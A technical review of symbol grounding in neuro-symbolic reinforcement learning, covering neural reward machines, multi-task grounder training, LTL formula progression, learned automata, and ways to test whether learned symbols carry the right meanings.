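The published counts assume that the agent has seen every possible trace. A real agent sees only the traces that its policy produces, and each missing trace is one fewer test for a wrong map to fail. Applied to the robot's task with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the counting formula gives very different results for different kinds of experience:

| Traces the agent has seen | Fitting maps |
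|---|---|
| All possible traces | 4 |
| All traces that never complete the task, including some with lava | 150 |
| All traces that neither complete the task nor touch lava | 750 |
| Only direct walks to the pickaxe and then the door, across empty cells | 125 |

In the second row, the agent has learned what lava is. But until it reaches the door after the pickaxe, a grounder that labels no image "door" predicts every reward correctly, and so does one that labels no image "pickaxe". In the third row, the agent has never stood on lava either, so the lava image could have any of the five names, which multiplies the count by five.

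The last row describes an agent that always succeeds. It has never visited the gem or the lava, so each could have any of the five names, giving 25 combinations. The other factor of five comes from the symbols it does see. For example, a grounder that labels every empty cell "pickaxe" and the real pickaxe "gem" still predicts success at the right moment. A successful policy may therefore not give the grounder good data, and the agent may need to wander, fail and reach the door too early.

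Marconato and colleagues showed the effect of narrow training data using digit addition. They trained models on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. One type of model scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits, even though the networks handled each digit separately.

Not every missing trace adds a shortcut. Umili and colleagues point out that most traces can never occur in the grid world, because the robot has to cross empty cells to get from one item to the next. They expect this to make the symbols harder to learn, but in the robot's task the number of fitting maps stays at four. A walk over empty cells to the door, without the pickaxe, rules out a grounder that labels those cells "pickaxe".

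Training the policy and the grounder together may produce some of these tests automatically. If the grounder labels empty cells "pickaxe", the machine state indicates from the first step that the robot already has a pickaxe. A policy that relies on this state will eventually go straight to the door and receive no reward. The next round of training can use that episode to correct the grounder. Mislabeling the gem has no such effect, because the policy behaves the same way whatever the grounder calls it.

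## Sharing one symbol classifier across many tasks

A robot whose only task is to reach the pickaxe and then the door can mistake gems for empty cells without losing any reward. If it sometimes has to fetch a gem, the same mistake makes it miss a reward, and the grounder can learn from that. Training on several tasks can therefore resolve symbol meanings that a single task leaves ambiguous, provided that the tasks share one grounder and the agent knows which formula applies in each episode.

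### What a second task rules out

With several tasks, a wrong map α from true symbols to predicted ones has to survive all of them. The condition for a fitting map becomes:

**φᵢ(α(x)) = φᵢ(x) for every task i and every trace x observed in task i**

Marconato and colleagues derived the equivalent condition in 2023 for tasks that don't involve time. The set of maps that fit all the tasks is the intersection of the sets that fit each task, so adding a task can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

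With five symbols, 27 maps fit the task "a, then b". They keep a and b and send each of c, d and e to c, d or e. The task "c, then d" also has 27, which keep c and d and send each of a, b and e to a, b or e. A map that fits both tasks must keep a, b, c and d. It must also keep e, the only symbol in both {c, d, e} and {a, b, e}, so only the correct map fits both tasks.

Not every pair of tasks works this well:

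| Pair of tasks | Maps that fit each task | Maps that fit both | Remaining confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b; c, then d | 27 | 1 | none |
| a, then b; b, then a | 27 | 27 | c, d and e |
| visit a and b; visit c and d | 54 | 4 | a with b, c with d |
| visit a and b; visit b and c | 54 | 4 | d with e |

Reversing the order of a and b gives a new task but no new information about the symbols. The tasks "visit a and b" and "visit c and d" don't determine what any of their four symbols mean, even when combined. If the second task is instead "visit b and c", the shared b makes it possible to determine the meanings of a, b and c.

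The number of tasks therefore matters less than whether they treat the symbols differently. If every errand forbids both broken glass and wet floors, the grounder can't learn to tell them apart, however many errands there are. Tasks of the form "a, then b" are efficient because each one identifies both symbols it mentions, and if only one symbol is left unmentioned across all the tasks, it can be identified by elimination. Two such tasks are enough for five symbols, and 16 would be enough for the 32 symbols of the surveillance videos.

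In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato and colleagues also warn that some combinations of tasks leave shortcuts. Suppose a network sees two pairs of handwritten digits, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, and the labels give each pair's sum and whether its first digit is larger. The network can still read the pairs as 3 with 6 and 4 with 1. They recommend using sums and products instead, and conclude that this leaves only the correct reading. That is not quite right for these pairs, because a network could swap 4 and 5 without changing their sum or product. Ruling out every wrong reading would take all three labels.

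The argument assumes that the grounder receives only the image. If it also received the formula, it could make a different mistake in each task, and the tasks would no longer constrain one another.

Marconato and colleagues mention the need to collect labels for every task as a drawback. This matters less in reinforcement learning, where the agent attempts one task per episode and needs only that task's reward. A person judging the episodes would give one verdict per episode, whether the agent was learning one task or fifty.

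### A network assembled from the formula

An agent can also learn many tasks without a grounder. Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, trained one small recurrent network for each symbol and each logical operator. To follow a formula, their program parses it into a tree and connects the corresponding networks to match. For "eventually gem, and always factory", the "and" network is at the top, with "eventually" and "always" below it and "gem" and "factory" at the bottom. Every network receives features of the agent's surroundings. At each step, each network sends a message down to its children and another up to its parent, and the state of the top network determines the action.

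The "gem" module has the same weights wherever it appears, as do the other modules, so a new formula needs no new weights. Training doesn't specify what each module stands for. Kuo and colleagues expect the modules to learn distinct meanings because each has to work in thousands of different formulas. The agent never sees the automaton, but the automaton determines its rewards: 1 for reaching an accepting state, −1 for a violation and 0.1 for a permitted step, with less for staying in the same state.

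Kuo and colleagues tested the agent in two domains. In the first, which was purely symbolic, it had to write a sequence of 15 symbols that satisfied a formula. After training on 10,000 formulas, it succeeded on 97% of them, 90% of new formulas of similar length and 39% of formulas about twice as long. In the second, a Minecraft-like grid, it trained on 4,000 formulas, and the corresponding success rates were 73%, 67% and 57%. To make the grid tasks feasible, Kuo and colleagues gave the agent its distance to the objects named in the formula. This distance is a strong hint about when a symbol holds, so the grid experiments were not entirely free of labels.

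The modules do not provide readable symbols. The "gem" module outputs a vector, not a probability that the robot has the gem, and that vector may combine what the robot sees, what it did earlier and where it should go next. Training also does not determine a unique encoding. If it had transformed all of a module's messages in some reversible way, and the receiving modules had learned to undo the transformation, the robot would behave identically. A researcher could train a second classifier to find "gem" in these vectors, but would need labels. In an NRM, by contrast, each output of the grounder multiplies the transition matrix of one named symbol, so someone can check its role.

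### A formula that shrinks as the agent makes progress

An agent with a grounder still needs a way to keep track of thousands of different tasks. A policy trained on the states of one automaton can't use those of another, since state 1 may mean "pickaxe visited" in one task and "apple visited" in the next. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) solved this problem for agents with known labels by giving the policy a formula that describes what remains to be done.

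The program updates this formula by progression, a set of rewriting rules from earlier work on planning. A symbol becomes "true" if it holds at the current step and "false" otherwise. "Next φ" becomes φ. For "until", the rule is:

**prog(φ U ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))**

Either ψ is satisfied from this step on, or φ holds now and the whole obligation carries over to the next step. For "not" and "and", the program progresses the parts separately.

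Take the robot's task in its "until" form, Φ = ¬lava U (pickaxe ∧ (¬lava U door)):

| Symbol at this step | Result of the rules | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| empty, gem or door | Φ | Φ |
| pickaxe | (¬lava U door) ∨ Φ | ¬lava U door |
| lava | false | false |

The simplification in the middle row is valid because any trace that satisfies Φ also satisfies ¬lava U door. Vaezipoor and colleagues run a simplifier after every step because the formulas would otherwise keep growing. Once the robot has the pickaxe, "door" turns the remaining formula into "true". The four possible results (Φ, ¬lava U door, true and false) correspond to the four states of the robot's reward machine, but the program computes only the ones that arise and never builds the automaton.

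Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that an agent that sees the environment state and the remaining formula can do as well as one that remembers its whole history. The agent needs the whole remaining formula, not just the next goal. In one of their examples, two rooms each contain a blue square. One room also contains a red square and the other a green one, and each door locks behind the agent. If the task is "blue, then red" and the agent knows only that blue comes next, it picks the wrong room half the time.

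A graph neural network turns the remaining formula into a vector for the policy by passing messages from the leaves of the formula's syntax tree to the root. Vaezipoor and colleagues pretrain this encoder in a toy environment, LTLBootcamp, where the agent acts by choosing which symbol to make true. This lets the encoder learn what "until" requires before the agent has to navigate.

The method works only for co-safe formulas, a restriction that *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) discusses. A formula is co-safe if success is certain after finitely many steps, which the method requires because the reward for success comes when the formula progresses to "true". "Never touch lava" on its own is not co-safe, because the agent could always touch lava later.

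*LTL2Action* assumes an error-free labeling function. Vaezipoor and colleagues ended the paper by asking whether an agent could learn that function and handle the resulting uncertainty.

### One grounder and ten thousand automata

Pannacci and colleagues took up that question in a paper for the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, presented in Montréal in August 2026. Their system combines formula progression for the policy with NRMs for the grounder. It works as follows:

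1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a formula from a fixed set of 10,000 and places the items at random.
2. At each step, the grounder classifies the image. The program progresses the formula with the most likely symbol, and the encoder turns the result into a vector.
3. A separate network extracts features from the same image. The policy receives these features together with the formula vector and picks an action.
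4. The reward is 1 when the true trace guarantees success, −1 when it guarantees failure and 0 otherwise. The episode ends at the first reward other than 0.
5. The program saves the images, the rewards and the formula. Later it loads the automaton of each saved formula into an NRM and trains the grounder to predict the rewards.

Each formula has its own NRM, but all the NRMs use the same grounder. The policy learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much one update can change the policy.

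The NRMs use the grounder's full probabilities because training needs derivatives, but progression uses only the most likely symbol because the policy needs a single formula. One error can therefore spoil the rest of an episode. If the grounder mistakes an empty cell for lava, the remaining formula becomes "false" and stays false, although the environment continues the task. This happens often early in training and becomes rare as the grounder improves. The saved images and rewards remain valid whatever the grounder predicted.

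Pannacci and colleagues pretrained the formula encoder for 10 million frames and then froze it. In a preliminary test with known labels, they compared a frozen pretrained encoder, a pretrained encoder that kept learning, and one without pretraining. Agents with either pretrained encoder learned much faster, and those with the frozen one did best. Without pretraining, some runs on the avoidance tasks had not converged after 20 million frames. They attribute the frozen encoder's advantage to poor early gradients from the untrained parts of the agent, which partly undo the pretraining if the encoder keeps learning. An unreliable grounder is another reason to keep the encoder frozen.

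The training set is fixed because translating formulas into automata is too slow to do during training. Even a training formula with four parallel sequences of five steps each can require an automaton with up to 6⁴ = 1,296 states, since each sequence can be at any of six stages. After training, the agent needs only the grounder and progression, so it can attempt formulas with twelve parallel sequences, for which the same bound is 6¹², or about two billion states.

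### Why rewards of 1, 0 and −1 were enough

With a single task and a sparse reward, the NRM agent had learned poorly. Pannacci and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of tasks. The form of those tasks may explain how variety helps.

For "pickaxe, then door", a success shows that the last image contains a door but gives much less information about when the robot visited the pickaxe. When the formulas vary, every item is sometimes the last one. Some formulas have only one goal, such as "reach the apple", and their reward is practically a label, with 1 meaning that the current image shows the apple and 0 meaning that it does not. An agent that moves at random will complete some of these short tasks, so the grounder can start learning before the policy is good.

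The avoidance tasks supply even more labels, because each formula forbids only one symbol, so every reward of −1 labels an image. In the grid world, the grounder learned faster and more consistently on these tasks than on tasks without prohibitions, which Pannacci and colleagues attribute to the additional signal from failures.

The program saves an episode only if it contains a nonzero reward, or if the progressed formula reached "true" or "false" although every reward was 0. In the second case, the grounder must have misread at least one image. The program discards the remaining episodes because they would otherwise fill the buffer, and the grounder's most likely symbols are already consistent with all their rewards.

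No experiment separates the effect of having many tasks from the effects of the other design changes. Compared with the earlier single-task agent, this one also had a different learning algorithm, a pretrained encoder, selected episodes, and easy tasks mixed in with hard ones. Training the same system on one formula, or on many formulas that all treat two items alike, would show how much the variety of tasks contributes.

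### Results in two environments

The grid world has 7 × 7 cells and five kinds of item: pickaxe, lava, door, apple and egg. Each kind occupies two cells. An agent that leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the other. FlatWorld is a continuous plane with coloured circular zones.

The ordered tasks consist of one or more sequences that the agent can work on in parallel, as in "egg, then door, and also apple, then pickaxe". Some steps accept either of two items. The avoidance tasks add a forbidden item. After training, Pannacci and colleagues also tested the agents on formulas with longer sequences and more sequences than before. In the grid world, for example, the ordered sequences grew from at most five steps in training to 15 in testing.

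The table shows the total reward per episode, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. The agent with true labels is equivalent to *LTL2Action* applied to images.

| Environment and tasks | Formulas | Learned grounder | Kuo and colleagues' method | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, ordered | as in training | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| | longer | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
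| | more sequences | 1.000 | 0.842 | 1.000 |
| Grid world, avoidance | as in training | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| | longer | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| | more sequences | 0.962 | −0.012 | 0.964 |
| FlatWorld, ordered | as in training | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| | longer | 0.991 | 0.805 | 0.998 |
| | more sequences | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
| FlatWorld, avoidance | as in training | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |
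| | longer | −0.207 | −0.250 | −0.175 |
| | more sequences | −0.185 | −0.299 | −0.152 |

In the grid world, having to learn the symbols put the agent at almost no disadvantage. The grounder's accuracy converged within 1 million frames, 5% of a training run, so the policy had nearly the whole run to learn with reliable symbols. On the longer avoidance tasks, the agent with the learned grounder scored 0.767, against 0.745 for the agent given true labels. This difference is probably variation between runs, since true labels cannot be a disadvantage in themselves. Both agents dropped by a similar amount from their training results, which suggests that the policy or the formula encoder caused the drop, not the symbols.

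These returns are better evidence than a single-task agent's returns about whether the grounder learned what the symbols mean. If the grounder had swapped the door and the apple, the agent would have lost track of its progress whenever a formula mentioned one of them before the final step. Across thousands of formulas, such an error would have shown in the returns. Pannacci and colleagues also measured the grounder's accuracy directly.

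The comparison with the method of Kuo and colleagues is weaker evidence about grounding, because that agent had to discover from rewards what "until" means and how to remember its progress, while the NRM agent received the automata and the progression rules. Vaezipoor and colleagues had already tested a simpler recurrent agent inspired by the same method in a grid of letters, where recognizing the symbols was easy. Without progression, it scored 0.32 on avoidance tasks, compared with 0.98 for their best agent. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in the logic.

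The baseline may also have been trained under worse conditions than its designers intended. Kuo and colleagues gave small rewards for permitted steps and presented short formulas first. Pannacci and colleagues list reward shaping and such a curriculum as future work, so their baseline apparently had neither. They also set its entropy bonus, which encourages exploration, to 0.001, compared with 0.01 for their own agent. Kuo and colleagues used 0.1, though with a different learning algorithm.

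### Good symbols and a failing policy

On the avoidance tasks in FlatWorld, the grounder exceeded 95% accuracy, but every policy failed, including the one with true labels. These were short tasks, with one or two zones to reach and one to avoid. The agent with the learned grounder had a total return of −0.008 and a discounted return of −0.059. The lower discounted return suggests that the agent was entering zones rather than staying away from them all. Its successes and failures roughly cancelled out in the total return, but the failures came sooner, so discounting reduced them less.

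Correct symbols are therefore not enough for a working policy. In *LTL2Action*, an agent solved nearly all of a similar set of avoidance tasks on a plane with coloured zones, but it received readings of its distance to the zones instead of images. The obstacle in FlatWorld may be learning to steer from images, though no experiment tested this.

The result also shows that a grounder can learn from a bad policy. An agent that keeps running into forbidden zones collects many rewards of −1, each of which labels an image. Learning the symbols is easier here than in the single-task experiments, where the agent had to master most of the task before some symbols affected the reward.

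On the ordered tasks in FlatWorld, the grounder also passed 95% but did not reach 100%, because it is hard to see exactly when the agent enters a zone. The largest drop compared with true labels, from 0.983 to 0.930, was on formulas with two sequences. Progression may contribute to this drop, because if the grounder marks a zone as reached slightly too early, the program crosses off that goal and the agent can turn away before it arrives.

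### Cells that hold no item

In the grid world, the five kinds of item fill 10 of the 49 cells, and the other 39 are empty. Pannacci and colleagues define only five symbols and assume that exactly one holds at each step, but they do not explain how the grounder should classify an empty cell.

The implementation must have a sixth output for "nothing here", or handle empty cells in some equivalent way, because five outputs that add up to one could not produce the reported results. With only those five, at least one item would have a probability of 0.2 or more on an empty cell. If the task were to reach that item, the NRM would predict success with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, after ten steps across such cells, while the true reward was still 0. Progression would also fail, because the most likely symbol would always be an item and the agent would appear to collect items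 on empty cells.

With a sixth class, two tasks like "a, then b" and "c, then d" would no longer be enough, because the classifier could still swap the labels for the fifth item and "nothing here". The training formulas mention all five items, so "nothing here" follows by elimination.

Empty cells can also make overall accuracy misleading. If the evaluation counts all cells equally, a grounder that labels every cell empty scores 39/49, or about 80%. The 95% accuracy in FlatWorld could be misleading for the same reason, since the agent can spend much of its time between zones. If four out of five images showed no zone and the grounder classified all of those correctly, 95% overall accuracy would mean only 75% accuracy inside the zones. Accuracy for each symbol would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the overall figure.

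### How far the evidence extends

Perception is still easy here, though harder than in the earlier grid world, where the items never moved. Every symbol depends only on where the agent is. In the grid world, the image is shifted so that the agent's cell is always in the centre, and each kind of item has a single icon, eight pixels wide, so the grounder only has to tell apart a handful of small pictures in a fixed place. It never has to recognize many different-looking doors, or a condition such as "the door is open" that can hold while the agent is elsewhere. The zones in FlatWorld never overlap, so at most one symbol is true in any image.

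The images are also free of noise, and Pannacci and colleagues propose testing noisy observations and symbols that go beyond location next. A larger vocabulary would need formulas that distinguish all of its symbols, and the agent would have to complete or violate enough of them by accident to start learning.

They also suggest training the grounder by evaluating formulas directly with fuzzy logic, which would remove the need for 10,000 automata. They cite T-ILR as a possible basis, but product semantics looks like the better starting point because it recognized far more symbols in the later comparison on image sequences.

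## Learning the automaton as well as the symbols

So far, the robot that fetches a pickaxe and then goes to the door has been given the transition table for its task, and has only had to learn which images belong in which column. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili don't provide the table either. The agent has to learn both the grounder and the automaton from observations and rewards alone. This would suit a designer who can recognize success but can't state what leads to it.

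### Trainable matrices

Dewidar and Umili keep the equations of the NRM but fill its matrices with trainable parameters, which pass through the row-by-row softmax described earlier:

- **Tₖ = softmax(θₖ/τ)** for each symbol k.
- **R = softmax(θ_R/τ)** for the rewards.
- **pₜ = softmax(g(xₜ; θ)/τ)** for the grounder g, which now outputs raw scores.

The loss is unchanged. The designer chooses the number of symbols and states, and the agent discovers the possible reward values by collecting rewards. With five symbols, a machine with five states has 125 transition parameters, and one with 30 states has 4,500.

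Training can now change which state a symbol leads to or which reward a state gives, as well as the grounder. The grounder and the matrices depend on each other from the start. If all five symbols had the same matrix, the grounder would learn nothing, because its predictions would not affect the belief. The matrices also could not develop different roles for different images if the grounder gave every image the same probabilities. Random starting weights provide small differences that training amplifies.

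Dewidar and Umili set the temperature to 0.5 and describe no schedule for lowering it. A fixed value of 0.5 doubles the parameters before the softmax, a change that training could make or reverse by itself. The fixed temperature therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished machine has definite transitions.

### Why the symbols lose their names

In a known table, the heading "pickaxe" belongs to a particular column, which ties the name to a role in the task. A learned table has no headings. In the earlier example of "a, then b", the grounder gave image 1 the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the layer computed

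0.5 · (0, 1, 0) + 0.3 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.2 · (1, 0, 0) = (0.5, 0.5, 0).

If the grounder exchanges its first two outputs and the first two matrices also change places, the sum becomes

0.3 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 1, 0) + 0.2 · (1, 0, 0) = (0.5, 0.5, 0).

These are the same terms in a different order. Renumbering the symbols and reordering the matrices to match leaves every belief, every predicted reward and the loss unchanged. Five symbols have 5! = 120 numberings. No amount of data can distinguish them, and training from random starting weights is equally likely to end in any of them. The numbering does not affect the policy, which receives only the belief over machine states.

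When the formula is known, only symbols with interchangeable roles can be swapped. When the automaton is learned too, even the pickaxe and the lava can swap numbers, because their columns are swapped with them. The states can also be renumbered, provided that the initial state stays first and the policy's input weights are reordered to match. Five states have 4! = 24 such numberings. Combined with the 120 symbol numberings, this gives each solution 120 × 24 = 2,880 equivalent versions. Only the rewards are fixed, because the agent observes them.

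The same ambiguity appears in a related problem in Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay's *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), which infers a reward machine and a labeling function from an expert's behaviour on small grids, without seeing any rewards. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. A solver searches for all combinations of machine and labeling that satisfy these conditions. Their previous method, in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), still needed the labels.

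For a patrol through four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid, the solver found 36 solutions. All of them grouped the cells into the correct rooms, and they differed only in the numbering of the labels and states. With one label and the initial state fixed, there are 3! ways to number the other labels and 3! ways to number the other states, which gives 3! × 3! = 36.

A fully learnable NRM would also find meaningful groups if it predicted every reward correctly on every possible trace, because it could then merge only things with identical columns in the true table, as when the table is known. The robot's task therefore needs four symbols, with gems and empty cells sharing one. If the designer allows five, the grounder can use the extra one for the gem, for half of the empty cells or for nothing. The true number of symbols can't be inferred from the reward, and a person has to name the symbols afterwards.

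### Higher rewards, but no automata to inspect

Dewidar and Umili reused the setup of the 2024 NRM experiments, with the map and image environments, the same eight tasks and five random seeds per task. They allowed five symbols, the true number, and tried both five and 30 states. The baseline agent used a two-layer LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.

The agents with a learned machine generally earned more reward during training than the baseline. The gap was largest on the avoidance tasks, and Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate and unambiguous penalties for touching a forbidden item. The number of states made almost no difference to the rewards, and each task produced similar curves in both environments.

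These training rewards are the only results Dewidar and Umili report. They don't show a learned automaton, measure how well the grounder recognizes symbols, or compare either with the true version. They don't include an agent that was given the true machine, so it's unclear how much reward the agents lost by having to learn it. They name assuming a known number of symbols as a limitation.

The similar results for five and 30 states are a reason to doubt that the agents learned the true automata. Visiting three items in any order takes eight states, and visiting a and then b, with c at any time, takes six, so no deterministic machine with five states can represent either task. But an agent that always visits the three items in the same order only has to remember how many it has visited, which takes four states. A machine with soft transitions can also distinguish more than five histories with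 five states, because its belief is a list of probabilities over the states. Rounding those transitions to get a readable automaton could then destroy the memory that the policy relied on.

It is also unclear why the learned machine outperforms the LSTM. The machine trains on saved episodes to predict rewards, whereas the LSTM apparently learns only through the policy's training. Testing an LSTM that is also trained to predict rewards would show whether the advantage comes from the automaton or from the additional training.

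### Triggers instead of symbols

Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, compared learned machines with the true ones, at least in size. Their method looks for conflicting rewards, such as when the robot steps from a certain cell onto the door and receives 0 in one episode and 1 in another. If the reward depends on the machine state, that state must have differed between the episodes, so something earlier in one of them must have changed it.

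An optimizer assigns a machine state to the beginning and end of every recorded step. The assignment must remove all conflicts while letting as few different steps as possible change the state. The optimizer starts with two states and adds another whenever no assignment works. The steps that change the state are the hidden triggers, which replace the symbols. In *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior*, Christoffersen (2023) had already learned state abstractions together with an automaton in a simpler domain.

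In Hyde and Santos's method, "ILP" stands for integer linear programming, a technique for optimizing whole-number variables. Dewidar and Umili mistakenly describe the method as inductive logic programming, but they are right that it needs discrete observations. A conflict arises only if exactly the same step occurs twice, which would rarely happen with camera images.

Hyde and Santos ran ten trials of each of four tasks in the office world, and the agents learned to perform all four optimally. In three tasks, the number of learned states matched the true machine. The fourth task, bringing both coffee and mail to the office, needs four states, but the learned machines averaged about 3.2. Some agents had settled on one order of collecting the two items and never needed a state for the other order. An agent can therefore earn an optimal return with an incomplete machine, which is another reason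 not to infer the automaton from the reward curves of Dewidar and Umili.

Intermediate rewards made the machine much easier to find. In a task about cooking, eating and leaving, the optimizer needed 4.4 seconds in total when the agent received a reward at each stage, and about 1,100 seconds when it received all of it at the end. When Hyde and Santos added a washing stage, the optimizer took 154 seconds with intermediate rewards. With the reward only at the end, it ran for more than 100,000 seconds without reaching a stable solution.

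### Known names and an unknown machine

A designer can also name the propositions and leave only the reward machine unknown. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent a list of propositions, such as "coffee" and "office", and an unreliable sensor for each. Parac and colleagues also start from given propositions.

In Verginis and colleagues' method, the agent stores a probability for each proposition in each cell and updates it with Bayes' rule. Suppose a cell has a 0.5 probability of containing coffee, and the sensor reports coffee in 80% of cells that have it and 30% of cells that don't. A positive reading raises the probability to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73. The agent treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least 0.5, and a solver finds the smallest reward machine that explains the rewards. If the probabilities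 change significantly, the agent discards the machine and starts again.

The word "coffee" keeps its meaning because the agent knows how often the coffee sensor is wrong. In one experiment, the sensor was always wrong. Because the agent knew this, it learned in a median of 776,000 steps, the same as with a perfect sensor.

Wrong labels can make it impossible for any reward machine to explain the rewards. In an example from Verginis and colleagues, a robot must carry coffee to an office without touching an obstacle. From the coffee, it can step onto an empty cell and then reach the office through either a second empty cell or an obstacle. If the agent mistakes the second empty cell for an obstacle, both routes produce the trace coffee, empty, obstacle, office, but only the route through the empty cell earns the reward. No machine can give two different rewards for the same trace. If the agent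 instead mistakes water for coffee, and the task accepts either drink, a machine can fit the rewards perfectly, so the agent cannot detect the mistake.

The same principle limits what a fully learnable NRM can learn about its symbols. Training corrects a wrong grouping of images only if the matrices can't compensate for it. When the number of episodes is limited, adding states lets the matrices compensate for more wrong groupings, so allowing 30 states in a task that needs four weakens the evidence about the symbols, even if the reward stays the same.

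Verginis and colleagues tested their method on 75 floor plans, where the agent had to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. The method inferred a reward machine on all 75. When the agent never updated its initial random labels, inference took unreasonably long on 12 plans. The median training time was 40,000 to 49,000 steps with label updates and 190,000 without them.

They also prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy if its labels eventually become correct and its episodes are long enough. But for their office world of 108 cells, the required length is more than 10³³ steps, and episodes in the experiment had at most 2,000, so the theorem doesn't cover the agent's success there. Machines with more than seven states took too long to infer.

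### What a person can read

Dewidar and Umili call their approach far more explainable than a recurrent network because an automaton is finite and compact. But even with a table of only five rows and five columns, someone who reads that symbol 3 leads from state 2 to state 4 learns little without knowing what symbol 3 means.

The machine's structure can suggest names for some symbols. If a symbol always leads to a state with a reward of −1 that the machine never leaves, it must stand for something forbidden. For other symbols, a person would have to look at the images that the grounder assigns to them. One advantage is that the person chooses the name after seeing the images, whereas with a known formula the grounder can attach the name "pickaxe" to images of gems. But some groups of images may have no sensible name, such as one that contains the gem and half of the empty cells.

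Hyde and Santos argue that their machines are readable because a machine can express "bring coffee to the office" without listing the robot's movements. They illustrate this with the true machine, which has named propositions. In a learned machine, the conditions are particular steps between cells, so a person still has to check what is in those cells.

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, provide a picture for each symbol. They record people's demonstrations of block-stacking and placement tasks in a simulator and cluster the video frames, assuming that sub-goals recur more often than other scenes. The frame nearest the centre of each cluster becomes its prototype, and the corresponding symbol holds whenever the current image is similar enough to that prototype. A person can see from the prototype which blocks are in place.

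This machine's state depends only on the last prototype it recognized, which is enough when the scene shows every finished step. It would fail if the robot had to visit the pickaxe and the gem, in either order, before the door, because after the gem the machine would be in the same state whether or not the robot had visited the pickaxe.

Krug and Neider use readable formulas over coordinates instead of pictures. Their algorithm starts with a one-state machine and infers a new machine whenever the current one's rewards differ from those observed. The user supplies either the possible formulas or templates for them. The formulas have a definite meaning because the coordinates do. A person can read from them where the robot has to go, but not that there is a pickaxe there. Conditions on individual pixels would be much harder to read.

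In Parac and Ardon's method, a language model turns an English task description into propositions and a reward machine before a vision-language model labels any images. The generated machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 runs, and in all 120 when the language model was also given the propositions. The task is known here, because the description states it, but nobody has to write a formula.

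The policy experiments used the experts' machines, so they tested the grounding but not the generated automata. Success rates ranged from 0.53 to 1.00 across 12 tasks. The lowest was for closing and locking a drawer and a window, where an agent with true labels reached 0.97. The propositions had clear names, but the vision-language model did not reliably recognize when the drawer and the window were closed.

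## Testing and correcting what the learned symbols mean

Someone has to check that the symbols' names are right, whether a designer chose them before training or after looking at the images. The agent's return can't show whether they are. According to Parac and colleagues, the labels that go into a reward machine must preserve enough information about an episode to determine its rewards and when it ends. In the task "visit the pickaxe and the gem in any order", a grounder that swaps the two items preserves all of this information. A low return isn't evidence of wrong symbols either, since every policy failed on the avoidance tasks in FlatWorld even though the grounder's accuracy was above 95%.

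### Accuracy on labeled images

The direct test runs the grounder on images it has not trained on, for which a person or a simulator has recorded the true symbols. Raw accuracy is the share of images for which the grounder outputs the true symbol. A second measure, which allows for swapped symbols, is the highest accuracy under any one-to-one renaming of the outputs. The table compares three grounders on five equally frequent symbols.

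| Grounder | Raw accuracy | Accuracy after the best renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps two symbols | 60% | 100% |
| Gives one symbol the name of another | 80% | 80% |
| Misreads a random fifth of each symbol's images | 80% | 80% |

Exchanging two outputs repairs the swap completely, but no renaming can repair the merge, because images of two different symbols get the same output and any renaming changes both in the same way. The swap has lower raw accuracy than the merge, even though only the merge has lost information.

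Both measures give the same result for a merge and for random errors, but a confusion matrix distinguishes them. It has a row for each true symbol and a column for each output, and each cell holds the number of images with that symbol and output. In a merge, all the images of two symbols fall in one column and another column is empty, whereas random errors scatter small numbers across the table.

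In their survey, Marconato and colleagues also describe a collapse score, the share of columns that contain no images. It is 0.2 for the merge in the table and 0 for the swap. A single stray image in the empty column would lower the merge's score to 0 as well, so the full matrix is more reliable.

The test images should include each symbol equally often, because otherwise empty cells can dominate overall accuracy. In a five-by-five grid with one gem and 21 empty cells, a grounder that labels the gem "empty" and every other cell correctly scores 96%, while one that only swaps "gem" and "empty" scores 12%.

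Choosing the renaming requires labeled images separate from those used to measure accuracy. Suppose a test has two symbols and one image of each, and the grounder guesses at random. Its raw accuracy averages 50%, but choosing the best renaming on the same two images raises the average to 75%.

A small number of labels is enough to find large errors. If a grounder misclassifies a tenth of the door images, it has only a 4% chance of classifying all 30 images in a random sample correctly.

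### Trying the symbols on another task

Rewards from another task can replace some of these labels. Suppose a grounder has learned the task "visit a and b" with the two symbols swapped. It predicts every reward correctly there. The designer then freezes it and connects it to the automaton for "a, then b":

| True trace | Trace after the swap | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | b, a | 0 | 1 |
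| b, a | a, b | 1 | 0 |

With the three symbols a, b and empty, the frozen grounder misclassifies 10 of the 27 possible three-step traces. One successful episode is enough to reveal the swap, without any labeled images.

The test should compare predicted with true rewards on a prepared set of episodes. A new policy's return is a less reliable test, even on the second task. The swapped grounder leaves the machine in its initial state after the agent visits a, so the machine's state doesn't tell the policy that the visit happened. But if the items never move, the agent might still succeed by following a fixed route past a and then b.

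A grounder can pass the test and still be wrong about symbols that neither task mentions. Experiments that train NRMs on a single task have not included a transfer test. Pannacci and colleagues come closest by testing on longer formulas, but those formulas use symbols that the grounder had already learned from thousands of others.

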